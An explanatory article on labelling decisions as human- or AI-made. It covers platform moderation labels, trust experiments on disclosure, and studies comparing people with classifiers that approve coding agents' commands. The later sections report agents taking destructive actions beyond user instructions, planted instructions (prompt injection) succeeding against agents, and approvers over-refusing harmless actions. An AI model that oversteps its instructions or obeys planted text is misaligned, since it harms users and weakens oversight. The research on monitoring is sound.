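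The European Commission opened formal proceedings against X during those first 100 days, partly over its moderation practices. Two years later, X's labels had barely changed. Trujillo and colleagues found about 220,000 statements from X for the second half of 2025. X marked nearly all of them as not automated and as concerning synthetic media, and reported acting on the day the content appeared. It sent almost nothing for the first 56 days of that period, and after that its statements typically reached the database about a month late. The database contained none of the 20.87 million actions that X, in its transparency report for the same six months, listed as taken on its own initiative under its terms of service.

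X's transparency report was nevertheless one of the best in the study. On a scale from 1 to 5, Trujillo and colleagues gave the report 4.67 for quality and X's database entries 1. They suspect that separate teams handle the two. X evidently keeps an internal record of which actions were automated, or it couldn't have calculated the percentages in its reports, but this information doesn't reach the database.

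### What counts as partly automated

Meta's labels show a disagreement about what counts as fully automated. In its 2023 report, Meta counted 46.68 million pieces of content that Facebook had removed automatically, about 94% of the total, and the share for Instagram was 98%. Yet it labeled no decisions in the database as fully automated and most as "partially automated". Meta says in its report that people check the accuracy of its systems against current posts. Trujillo and colleagues suggest that Meta may count this as human involvement, but they disagree with doing so because nobody takes part in the individual removal.

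If Dana reviews 50 of the shop model's refunds every Friday, she may well improve the model. But the label "partially automated" would still mislead a customer whose refund the model refused on Tuesday, because no person considered that claim. The label would be fair if a model had recommended the refusal and Dana had confirmed it. It might also be fair if Dana had judged one receipt to be forged and software had then refused every claim with an identical copy. The same label covers all three arrangements, although the chance that a person read the customer's claim differs greatly between them.

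The errors don't all exaggerate human involvement. In its report for September 2023, TikTok said that 45% of removals, excluding advertisements, were automatic, but in its database entries the share was 95%. The periods only partly overlapped, but that could hardly explain a difference of 50 percentage points. By 2025 the figures from the two sources roughly agreed.

For the second half of 2025, the database contained 48.98 million removals and other restrictions that YouTube imposed on advertisements under its terms and on its own initiative, and the report listed 48.25 million. Yet the report gave a far higher share of automated actions, even after Trujillo and colleagues counted partially automated decisions in the database as automated. Because the totals nearly match, missing statements can't explain much of this gap, and YouTube seems to have described largely the same actions in two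 different ways.

Since July 2025 the Commission has required a common format for the transparency reports and has adjusted the database to match. These changes made it possible for the first time to compare the reports using software. But they didn't define "partially automated", and Trujillo and colleagues ask for explicit definitions. Without them, two platforms with identical procedures could choose different labels in good faith.

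### What self-reporting leaves unchecked

The database's software rejects a statement if the `automated_decision` field is empty or contains an invalid value. It cannot detect when a platform labels a model's decision "not automated". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission constantly monitors the quality of the data and runs consistency checks. Such checks can find impossible dates or suspicious patterns, but the information needed to confirm who made a decision is in the platform's own systems.

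Outside researchers also can't look at the post and judge for themselves, because the statements describe each decision without including or identifying the content, which protects users' privacy. The recipient of a statement knows which post it concerns, but usually knows no more than the researchers about who removed it.

Omissions are as serious as false labels. In the second half of 2025, YouTube reported 29.95 million own-initiative actions on users' content, but the database contained only about 170,000. Snapchat reported 19.79 million, and the database contained about 690,000. Any percentage calculated from the statements describes only the decisions that a platform chose, or managed, to submit. If automated decisions are more likely to be missing, the database will overstate the share of decisions made by people, even if every label is correct.

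Very large platforms' transparency reports must also include figures on how accurate their automated systems are, which the labels lack. Facebook reported a precision of 96% and a recall of 52%, meaning that its systems were usually right when they flagged content but found only about half of what they should have. YouTube reported an accuracy of 98.9% for users' content and a recall of only 0.15%. Both figures can be true because, when few posts break the rules, a system that flags almost nothing will be right about nearly every post. Someone deciding how far to rely on a "fully automated" decision would need figures like these beside the label, as well as the equivalent for human moderators, which the requirement doesn't cover.

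A platform may prefer one label over another because it wants users to believe that a person considered their case, or investors to believe that it needs few moderators, much as Presto wanted investors to believe that its drive-through ordering needed few people. The studies don't show that any platform chose its labels for these reasons. Carelessly written software and vague definitions could explain most of their findings.

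The comparison worked because the law required X to give two accounts of the same decisions. With only the database entries, outsiders would have had little more than an implausible pattern of dates, and with only the published totals, they would have had no individual labels to question. But an outsider can't tell which of a company's two accounts is wrong when they disagree, and both may contain the same mistake when they agree.

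Trujillo and colleagues recommend that software check the reports against the required format before publication, which would remove many clerical errors. Checking whether the labels are true would require comparing them with the platforms' internal records, which researchers have also proposed. The database already contains the identifiers needed for this comparison, since each statement has one that is unique within its platform. A regulator could pick 1,000 of X's statements at random, request the moderation log for each, and count how many logs contain any trace of a human moderator.

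## Experiments on how human and AI labels change trust

Truthful labels help readers only if they lead to better use of the decisions. In many experiments on labels, researchers show all participants the same text or advice and tell some that a person produced it and others that AI did, so any difference in their reactions comes from the label. But researchers have usually measured how much people trust the content, and less often whether the label helps them tell good content from bad.

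### Equal trust with different results

Suppose two finance teams at the shop each receive the same 100 approved refunds, an unusually bad batch in which half of the approvals are wrong. Each team pays 50 and holds the other 50.

| | Correct refunds paid | Wrong refunds paid | Right decisions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Day team** | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 50 of 100 |
| **Night team** | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 90 of 100 |

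The teams accepted the same share of approvals, but the day team's decisions were no more accurate than chance. If the shop adds the label "approved by a person" and the day team then pays 60 refunds, 30 correct and 30 wrong, its trust has risen by ten percentage points, but it still makes 50 right decisions.

A researcher who counted only how often each team accepted an approval would miss the difference between the teams. Measuring how accurately a team relies on advice requires both rates introduced earlier, one for correct advice and one for wrong advice.

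### Sales calls and cooperation games

Two experiments from 2019, before ChatGPT, suggested that telling people they were dealing with a machine could lead to worse results. In one, *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a sales call from either a chatbot or a human worker. Chatbots that didn't identify themselves sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. When a chatbot identified itself before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. Customers also cut the calls short and considered the disclosed chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

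Luo and colleagues attributed the drop in purchases to a prejudice against machines, because the undisclosed chatbots had been effective at selling. But the experiment counted purchases and did not test whether customers needed what they bought, so it can't show whether disclosure made their decisions better or worse.

The effects of trust are easier to judge in a game, where the players' winnings show whether trust benefited them. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) had 698 people play at least 50 rounds each, with about half of the people playing against another person and the rest against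 a learning algorithm. They told about half of the players the truth about their partner and lied to the rest.

People who played against the algorithm cooperated 46% of the time, compared with 41% for people who played against a person. But players who knew they faced an algorithm cooperated about ten percentage points less than those who thought it was a human, which eliminated the algorithm's advantage. Their distrust lasted through all 50 rounds, although they could see how their partner behaved. Another 190 people read before playing that they would probably do better if they treated the algorithm like a human, but this advice made essentially no difference.

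Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues didn't directly measure whether players relied on the algorithm the right amount. But players who cooperated more with the algorithm tended to earn more, so the true label probably cost many players money.

### Identical news and identical sympathy

In UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma*, the marketing researcher Luca Cian describes two experiments that he and three colleagues published in 2022. More than 4,000 people took part. The label "AI-generated" lowered their trust in a news story by 7 to 14 percentage points, whether the story was true or false.

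These experiments included both true and false stories, so they also show how the label affected accuracy. It made people more sceptical but not noticeably better at telling true stories from false ones. Suppose the label lowers belief in both kinds by ten percentage points, and a newspaper publishes 90 true stories and 10 false ones. An average reader would then doubt nine more true stories and one more false one. On a website where most stories were false, the same label would do more good than harm.

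Labels can also change how people judge messages that have no correct answer. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin et al., 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants received AI-written replies to their emotional situations. Participants found replies labeled as human more empathic and supportive than those labeled as AI, and felt more positive and fewer negative emotions after reading them. Some participants suspected, without prompting, that AI had helped write the replies labeled as human, and this suspicion lowered their ratings.

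According to *AI-Generated Empathy* (2026), a review of such research, people rate AI's language as more empathic than humans', but rate a text as less empathic when they think AI wrote it. They still prefer human empathy, even when they have to wait for it.

This preference seems reasonable. Someone who writes about a bereavement may want another person to have read the message and cared, and good wording can't provide that. A false human label would deceive them about whether they had received it.

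### The penalty for admitting AI use

Disclosure can also affect trust in the person who discloses. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports on 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, with more than 5,000 participants. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less.

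Schilke and Reimann (2026) later used written interviews and experiments with invented scenarios to find out why, in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*. People saw the use of AI as a departure from the normal way of working and a sign of less effort and commitment, and it made them doubt that the work expressed the person's own judgement.

A professor who grades with AI could give every student the right mark and still raise all three concerns, so the 16% drop doesn't show whether students had previously trusted the professor's marks too much or too little. Ober doesn't report whether trust matched accuracy.

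Disclosing that a model made the decision could reduce trust in the shop's refunds desk as a whole. A customer who reads "a model approved your refund" has been paid and has little reason to question the decision, but may conclude that the shop doesn't take complaints seriously.

### When people prefer a machine

People prefer AI's judgement in some settings and human judgement in others. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combines 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. For each setting, coders rated how capable people think AI is and how much people think the task calls for attention to an individual's circumstances. People preferred AI when they considered it more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment, and preferred humans otherwise. For example, according to MIT Sloan, people tend to prefer AI's judgement for predicting a product's sales and estimating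 the period of a painting.

The preference for AI in such settings had an effect size of *d* = 0.27, meaning that the average rating of AI was 0.27 standard deviations higher than the average rating of humans. The standard deviation measures how widely individual ratings vary. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of AI would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a human about 58% of the time. The effect is real but small, and many people would prefer a human.

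Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 consumers and found an average aversion to AI of *d* = −0.21. They argue that this aversion depends strongly on context, is changing quickly and often results from how researchers study it. In their data, it varied with the field and with the name used for the AI.

Labeling a refund decision as a model's could therefore raise trust in some cases and lower it in others. Customers might welcome a model that checks whether a receipt falls within 30 days, but object to one that decides whether a funeral excuses a late return. Either reaction could be mistaken, because the preference depends on how capable people *believe* AI to be. If they overestimate a model's ability to spot forged receipts, the label will lead them to trust decisions they should check.

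### Doctors who doubted the advice and followed it

People may also rate a source lower without relying on it less. In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube and colleagues asked 265 physicians to diagnose patients from chest X-rays using written advice. Human experts wrote all of the advice, but the researchers attributed some of it to an AI system. They also made some of it wrong to measure whether physicians relied on the advice only when it was correct.

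Radiologists rated advice on reading X-rays as lower in quality when it appeared to come from AI, but physicians with less experience of the task did not. Wrong advice led to worse diagnoses whichever source the researchers named, so the label did not protect radiologists from the advice's mistakes even though it changed their opinion of it.

The physicians in the study had no real patients to harm, so they may have been less careful than usual. Still, the result suggests that if the shop's finance clerks say in a survey that they distrust the model's approvals, managers can't assume the clerks check those approvals more closely. The managers would have to look at which refunds the clerks stop.

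### "Checked by a human"

Schilke and Reimann found that disclosing AI use lowered trust even when the disclosure said that a person had reviewed the result. In *Ties of Trust* (Paraschou, Karamanidis and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, people appeared to trust AI more when they read that humans had validated its work.

That study had 29 participants, mostly students, who used a tool that analyses Greek political speeches with ChatGPT. Everyone saw two charts of how polarising the speeches were and rated the accuracy of the results on a five-point scale. Fourteen participants read that ChatGPT had produced both charts by different methods. The other 15 read that humans had validated the second chart.

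| Average rating of accuracy | First chart | Second chart | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT produced both** | 2.86 | 3.50 | 0.64 |
| **Humans validated the second** | 2.93 | 3.93 | 1.00 |

Paraschou and colleagues conclude that human involvement significantly increased trust. But ratings of the second chart rose even without the human label, so most of the increase probably came from the chart itself. The label can account for about 0.36 points. The confidence intervals for the two ratings of the second chart overlap (3.06 to 3.94 and 3.79 to 4.07), and with so few people the difference could be due to chance.

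The researchers then told everyone that data journalists had checked the second chart. The average rose to 3.86 among those who had not previously heard of any human check, and stayed at 3.93 among the rest. In interviews, some participants worried that journalists would be politically biased, and one thought machines could be more objective about politics than people.

These findings are compatible with Schilke and Reimann's because the comparisons differ. Someone may trust AI with human review more than AI alone and still trust it less than work with no mention of AI. For an operator choosing between "a model decided" and "a model decided and a person checked", the second label is likely to attract more trust, if it has any effect.

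If the check is only a nominal sign-off, customers have no good reason for the extra trust. Paraschou and colleagues measured how accurate people thought the chart was but did not test whether they could spot a wrong one.

Participants reacted to being able to check the tool's analysis themselves. When the tool showed an analysis of a speech, 27 of the 29 pressed a button to read the speech. Later charts didn't offer this option, and the average rating fell from 3.9 to 3.76 for one politician's speech and to 3.17 for another's. Participants' own views of the politicians may explain part of this drop.

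### Telling customers that people work behind a chatbot

Human labels can also change what people write. For *More Than a Bot?* (2023), Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues worked with a telecommunications company whose customers chatted with "Lisa, an automated chatbot". When the software's confidence in its interpretation of a message was below 95%, it passed the message to an employee, who could confirm its suggested answer, edit it or write a new one. Employees stepped in during 60.8% of chats, but the company had not told customers about them before the experiment.

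Over two weeks in February 2019, the researchers randomly assigned 8,966 customers to one of four versions of the chat. The versions differed in when customers read that a human colleague would answer if Lisa couldn't: at the start, only when an employee stepped in, at both points, or never. Customers who learned about the employees wrote longer and more complex messages in fuller sentences, as they would to a person. The notice at the start had the stronger effect. In a second experiment, the researchers traced the change to people's wish to make a good impression on whoever might be reading.

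These messages were harder for the software to handle, so employees had more work. This gives a company a financial reason to conceal its workers, apart from any prejudice among customers. That reason may have weakened since 2019, because current language models process full sentences far better.

The study measured writing style and workload, and it shows that people write differently when they know a person may read their words. It did not measure whether customers relied on the right answers.

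### Labels compared with information about reliability

A label such as "model" leaves the reader to guess how good the model is, so an alternative is to tell the reader directly. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways of doing this with 272 participants. Participants used facts such as a person's age, education and working hours to decide whether that person earned more than $80,000 a year. Most had help from an AI that was right in 32 of the 40 paid rounds.

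Some participants saw only the AI's suggestion, while others also received one of three kinds of information about its reliability. The table shows how each kind changed the odds of participants following a suggestion, compared with seeing the suggestion alone. Odds are the number of times people follow a suggestion for each time they don't.

| Information about the AI | All suggestions | Correct suggestions | Wrong suggestions |
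|---|---|---|---|
| **It is right 80% of the time overall** | +31% | +32% | +33% |
| **Its confidence in this suggestion** | +36% | +106% | −7% |
| **How often it is right about similar people** | +31% | +123% | −18% |

The overall figure and the figure for similar people raised compliance by the same amount. But the overall figure led people to follow both correct and wrong suggestions more often, while the figure for similar people mainly led them to follow more of the correct ones. This is the difference between the two finance teams, found here in a real experiment. The changes for wrong suggestions could be due to chance, but in the two groups with information about each case, the changes for correct suggestions are too large to be explained that way.

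The benefit to final decisions was modest. Participants without any help got about 31 of 40 right, and those who saw the AI's confidence got 33. Someone who followed every AI suggestion would have got 32. The groups' ratings of how much they trusted the AI did not differ significantly, so a questionnaire alone would not have shown the improvement.

Information about a case can also mislead. Behzad and colleagues chose incorrect AI suggestions so that half of them came with a high confidence or accuracy figure. The odds of following those suggestions nearly tripled among participants who saw the AI's confidence and almost doubled among those who saw its accuracy for similar people. When the figure for an incorrect suggestion was low, the odds of following it fell by 39% in the confidence group and 45% in the accuracy group.

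Everyone who had help knew that it came from AI, so the experiment doesn't test a human label. It does suggest that the shop's labels should be specific. In the earlier example of claims in English and Portuguese, the finance clerk would have known what to recheck from the label "Approved by a person; 12% of such approvals were wrong for claims in Portuguese", but not from "person" or "3% wrong". The shop can supply the 12% figure only if it audits enough refunds of each kind.

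*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025), however, found that calibrating a model's probabilities changed neither people's stated trust nor how closely their decisions followed the forecasts. Calibrated probabilities match real frequencies, so it rains on about 80% of the days with an 80% forecast. The study compared them with the model's raw probabilities, using forecasts of rain for 150 people and forecasts of whether borrowers would repay a loan for 175 people.

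Decisions followed the forecasts more closely when the researchers also adjusted the numbers for the way people perceive them. According to prospect theory, a theory from behavioural economics, people give a stated probability *p* the weight

```
w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)
```

The researchers set γ to 0.71, which means people would treat a stated 90% about as they should treat 79%. When the true probability was high, they therefore showed people a higher number, so that people would perceive the true probability accurately.

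Displaying a reliability figure known to be wrong might help someone make a low-stakes decision, such as planning a picnic, but it would be dangerous in a label that shows whether a person or a model made a decision. If a clerk read that an approval was 90% reliable when the shop knew the true figure was about 80%, the clerk would have good reason to complain. An auditor who compared the displayed figures with the outcomes would find that the figures were false.

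### What people say they want

In a survey led by the non-profit Trusting News and cited by UVA Darden, 94% of news readers wanted to know when journalists used AI, 87% wanted to know why, and 92% wanted proof that humans had checked any AI-generated material. In another survey, from 2025, only 32% of Americans trusted AI.

These figures don't show how many readers would open a notice or act on it, because ticking "yes" in a survey takes no effort. In experiments, readers who see a notice often trust the article less. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) varied how much detail a newspaper gave about its use of AI and found that some disclosures lowered trust and others didn't. It describes a trade-off between readers' wish for more transparency and their trust in the news.

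Readers can consistently want AI use disclosed and trust an article less once it is, though some commentators treat this as a paradox. They may want to know about AI use because they intend to trust it less. Similarly, a used-car buyer who asks about past crashes and learns of one will offer less, but will still be glad to have asked. The drop in trust harms the publisher, but it harms readers only if their earlier level of trust was justified.

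### Whether prejudice justifies silence

Some evidence supports the earlier argument that customers' prejudice can justify leaving off a label. In both the sales calls and the cooperation game, people treated the machine worse even though it did well, and in the game a short explanation didn't remove the prejudice.

The usual reply is that people will be angrier if they find out later. Schilke told Ober that when someone else exposes a person's use of AI, trust falls even further than it does after an admission. That supports honesty only if exposure is likely enough. Let *D* be the trust that an operator loses by disclosing, *E* the trust it loses if someone exposes it, and *p* the probability of exposure. On average, silence costs the operator less trust when:

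```
p × E < D
```

Suppose disclosure lowers trust by 16 points and exposure lowers it by 24 (both figures are invented). Silence then loses less trust on average unless the chance of exposure is above two-thirds. An operator that cared only about its reputation could take the finding as a reason to hide things better.

Companies run a greater risk than individuals, though. A job applicant who used AI for one cover letter may never be asked about it, but a shop has staff who leave, suppliers who keep logs and thousands of customers who can compare experiences. A single leak would expose every concealed decision. Cigna's and OpenAI's practices became public through internal documents. Suspicion can also do damage without a leak, as it did in Rubin and colleagues' studies when participants guessed that AI had helped.

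*Trust me, I'm a bot* (2021) reports that telling customers they were dealing with a chatbot reduced their trust when the service was critical to them, which made them less willing to stay with the company. But when the chatbot failed to solve their problem, customers who had been told were more likely to stay than those who hadn't, possibly because they expected less of it or were readier to forgive.

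It is also unclear how long the prejudice will last. Luo and colleagues found that customers with experience of AI reacted less badly to disclosure, but Reimann told Ober that trust fell even among people who used AI often. In an article for the University of Arizona, the researchers leave open whether the penalty will fade as AI becomes more common and more reliable. Customers can't learn that a company's AI system works well if the company conceals that it uses one.

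Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues think the people who deal with the machines, rather than a company alone, must choose whether to accept concealment in return for better results. They would have to agree to a general policy in advance, because a machine that asks "May I pretend to be human?" reveals that it is a machine. The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, commenting on the study in Nature Middle East (2019), hoped people would have a right to know in most situations, and at least wherever an interaction could cause material or psychological harm.

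Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues cite orchestra auditions as a precedent for agreed ignorance. Musicians play behind a screen so that the jury can't judge them by their sex. But the jury knows the screen is there. The shop could similarly announce that both people and software review refunds and that it doesn't reveal which handled a particular claim. A customer could then allow for the possibility of a machine, or shop elsewhere.

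## Experiments on how well people and models catch bad actions

Whether readers should trust a decision more or less when it is labeled as a person's or a model's depends on how well each refuses bad actions. Much of the recent evidence comes from coding agents, because developers answer enough permission requests for researchers to count their mistakes.

### One dangerous command in each session

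In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode, in which a classifier decides whether to approve actions, the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the tests behind that decision. In the main test, a research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Nothing dangerous could run, because only the displayed text had changed.

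The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Only the classifier stopped 800 of them, and only the tester stopped 6. The remaining counts follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

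The testers also got worse as a session went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same throughout.

### The risk that remains after approval

These rates make it possible to work out what a decision-maker label would tell someone reading the log. Let *d* be the share of proposed commands that are dangerous, *m* the share of dangerous commands that the approver lets through, and *s* the share of safe commands that the approver lets through. Then:

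```
P(dangerous | approved) = d × m / (d × m + (1 − d) × s)
```

Suppose 1 command in 100 is dangerous and every safe command passes, so *d* is 0.01 and *s* is 1. The value of *m* is 0.864 (910/1,053) for the testers and 0.110 (116/1,053) for the classifier.

| Who approved the command | Dangerous commands approved, out of 100 | Chance that an approved command is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody (everything runs)** | 100 | 1.00% |
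| **A person, after 50 or more prompts** | 95 | 0.95% |
| **A person, on average** | 86 | 0.87% |
| **A person, early in a session** | 83 | 0.83% |
| **Hidden, an even mix of people and classifier** | 49 | 0.49% |
| **The classifier** | 11 | 0.11% |

A command that a person approved is nearly eight times as likely to be dangerous as one that the classifier approved. These approvals therefore don't meet the condition set out earlier for hiding who approved a refund, which is that an approval must be equally likely to be right whoever gave it. If people and the classifier each review 5,000 commands, about 49 dangerous ones get through, 43 of them approved by people. An auditor who can see the labels could find nearly 90% of the dangerous commands by checking only the half that people reviewed, compared with about 50% by checking a random half without labels.

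In these experiments, approval by a person is hardly better than no approval at all. But people in the experiments on trust tended to give more credit to work that a human had checked, so many readers would look for bad actions in the wrong half of the decisions.

The figure of 1 in 100 is invented, and the share in ordinary work is probably much lower. A lower share would shrink all the percentages but leave the ratio between them almost unchanged. The assumption that all safe commands pass matters even less. Anthropic didn't report how many safe commands the classifier blocked in this study, but its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a rate of 0.4% for an earlier version, measured on 10,000 real actions by employees. At that rate, the classifier would wrongly block about 40 of 9,900 safe commands, and the risk after its approval would still round to 0.11%. Those 40 mistakes would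 slow the agent down, since it has to find another way or ask the user.

### Adding a person to the classifier

Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped only slightly more dangerous commands than the classifier did by itself. Together they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%), compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. A company that required both approvals would need its developers to answer every prompt to catch six more dangerous commands in a thousand.

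The testers caught 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed. They refused 13.6% of all the dangerous commands, and at that rate they would have caught about 16. Some commands were evidently hard for both, which is a problem for any design that relies on a second reviewer having different blind spots.

The testers answered every prompt, but a company could send its reviewers only the few commands the classifier is unsure about. With fewer prompts, reviewers might stay as alert as the testers were at the start, although even then the testers missed more than four in five. Reviewers might also do worse if they assume the classifier has already caught anything serious. The experiment did not test this arrangement.

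### How far the result carries

The testers were paid to work on a stranger's project, so they may have read deletion commands less carefully than a developer whose own thesis or customer database was in the folder. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. The commands were designed to be "clearly dangerous", so the result is weak evidence about borderline ones. Anthropic sells the classifier and ran the study to decide whether to make it the default, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the experiment. Still, these limitations seem unlikely to explain the whole gap between 13.6% and 89%.

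Data from real work is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. It counted sessions with an action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was about as serious as deleting rows from a production database. These made up 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

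The classifier does worse when the harm depends on what the user meant. For the earlier article, Anthropic tested it on 52 actions from real sessions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, and it let 17% of them through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as destructive but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" some work knows whether that includes deleting the history, but the classifier has to infer this. Anthropic called the classifier "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and in August it still recommended that people review changes to such infrastructure themselves. The 13.6% figure doesn't contradict this advice, because it measures how people review a long series of prompts in practice, and few of those people were being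 careful.

The study's main limitation for the question of disclosure is that testers answered the agent directly and never saw anyone else's approval. The experiment shows that it matters who approved a command, but it can't show what a later reviewer would do with that information.

### OpenAI's reviewer agent

In April 2026, OpenAI published its own figures for the reviewer agent in Codex. To measure how much the agent gets in the way, Trębacz and colleagues gave it real requests from inside the company and compared its answers with those of users who had approved the same kind of request. The agent approved 99.1% of the requests. If people approve nearly everything, their approval is weak evidence that a request should be approved, so some of the other 0.9% may have been requests that users should have refused too.

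To measure safety, they relied on artificial test cases, because truly dangerous actions are rare in OpenAI's own traffic.

| Test | Share correctly refused |
|---|---|
| **The agent goes beyond what the user wanted** | 90.3% |
| **Someone has planted instructions to mislead the agent** | 99.3% |
| **A hard set of monitoring problems** | 96.1% |

The second figure covers only the most serious categories. It falls to 90.2% when deleted and altered data are included, mostly because the reviewer considered those cases too minor to stop, and OpenAI's researchers often agreed. In the third figure, a sequence counts as caught if the reviewer would have refused any action in it, which is easier than picking out the bad action.

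These numbers are close to Anthropic's 89%, but the companies used different test cases, so the comparison means little. OpenAI also had no human comparison group. People might have refused 90% of its cases too, though the Anthropic study makes that seem unlikely.

Anthropic commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to compare how often planted instructions led OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents to do harm. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19.03% of attempts succeeded without a reviewer and 5.83% with the reviewer agent. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Even without auto mode, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so most of the difference between the products came from the agents rather than their approvers. OpenAI had released a new version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published the result.

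A model that refuses too much is also a poor approver. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested model approvers on harmless actions that closely resembled harmful ones. The approvers wrongly refused 16% of these actions, or about 2% after the researchers set aside an artefact in their test material. The same paper points out that an approver protects only against the actions it is asked about. OpenAI's reviewer has this limit too, because it never sees what Codex does inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues write that testers managed to mislead the reviewer, and that nobody should treat it as a guarantee.

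### Why people approve commands and reject plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic found that the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval before starting work, so they are evidently capable of saying no.

A plan is written in ordinary language and arrives before any work has been done, when changing course is easy. These are reasons to have people review plans and leave commands to software, but the two rates don't support that conclusion because they measure different things. Someone may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring a different design, while most commands are harmless and should be approved. To compare the rates fairly, a researcher would have to plant dangerous steps in plans as well.

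There is better evidence that the prompts are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let everything run without prompts. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not what it would do to the files. A request to run a short script can look routine whatever the script does. Dana would have the same problem if her screen showed "run refund tool, order 7716" without the amount.

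People may also overestimate how carefully they review. In a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 47.7% of software practitioners believed they read permission requests carefully. One interviewee described clicking through repeated prompts without looking closely, and another sometimes turned the prompts off right away. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that approve some shell commands in advance, and most of those rules were broad enough to let the agent run nearly anything. Without a classifier, these users' agents would often run commands with no review.

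A clearer display doesn't necessarily solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent's work. With the usual long list of steps and summaries, participants missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed. If the shop redesigned Dana's screen, she might honestly say it helped while stopping no more bad refunds than before.

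*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that there is little evidence on whether developers who check an agent's code well also answer its prompts well, because research on the two tasks has developed separately.

### Whether being identifiable makes people check

One argument for labels is that people work more carefully when their name is on the result. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that people thought more carefully about a judgement when they expected to have to justify it. Aviation researchers later asked whether this also holds for people who rely on automated aids, which can lead them to miss problems that their instruments show.

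*Automation*, a report for NASA by Skitka, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights and had to respond to 100 events. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. The aid failed to announce six events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these, although they knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges were always right. They also underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%, but as with the radiologists who doubted AI advice, their low opinion of it didn't lead to more checking.

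Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. The aid did harm mainly in the rare cases where it was wrong, which are the cases a human approver is there to catch.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick then tested accountability as a remedy in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Participants who were told they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer unannounced events and followed fewer wrong instructions. In a later experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students had to tell friends from enemies in simulated combat. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more mistakes than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among students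 who were accountable for their results.

The results were less encouraging for professional pilots. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made some pilots in a simulator accountable, but this had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they *felt* accountable checked the automation more, but the feeling may not have caused the checking, since a conscientious pilot may feel accountable and also check the instruments. Professionals may also feel responsible already, so a researcher's instruction adds little.

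Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two published experiments on accountability in people supervising automation, and noted that the researcher had been present in that work as an authority figure. Most office workers make decisions without anyone watching them like this. Wilkins had 40 people play a computer game with an automated partner, telling half that an interview would follow and the other half that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed in how much they shared with the partner and in their scores. They didn't differ significantly in how ready they felt to justify their decisions, so it is unclear whether the promised interview made them feel accountable. Nobody has established how long such effects last either, which matters for someone who approves refunds every working day.

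In the experiments that worked, participants expected to explain themselves to somebody. A name in a log doesn't create that expectation if nobody reads the log. Cigna's doctors allegedly signed denials in seconds even though their names were on them. If the shop wants the `approver_id` field to make Dana more careful, a manager probably has to discuss some of her decisions with her, including approvals that turned out badly.

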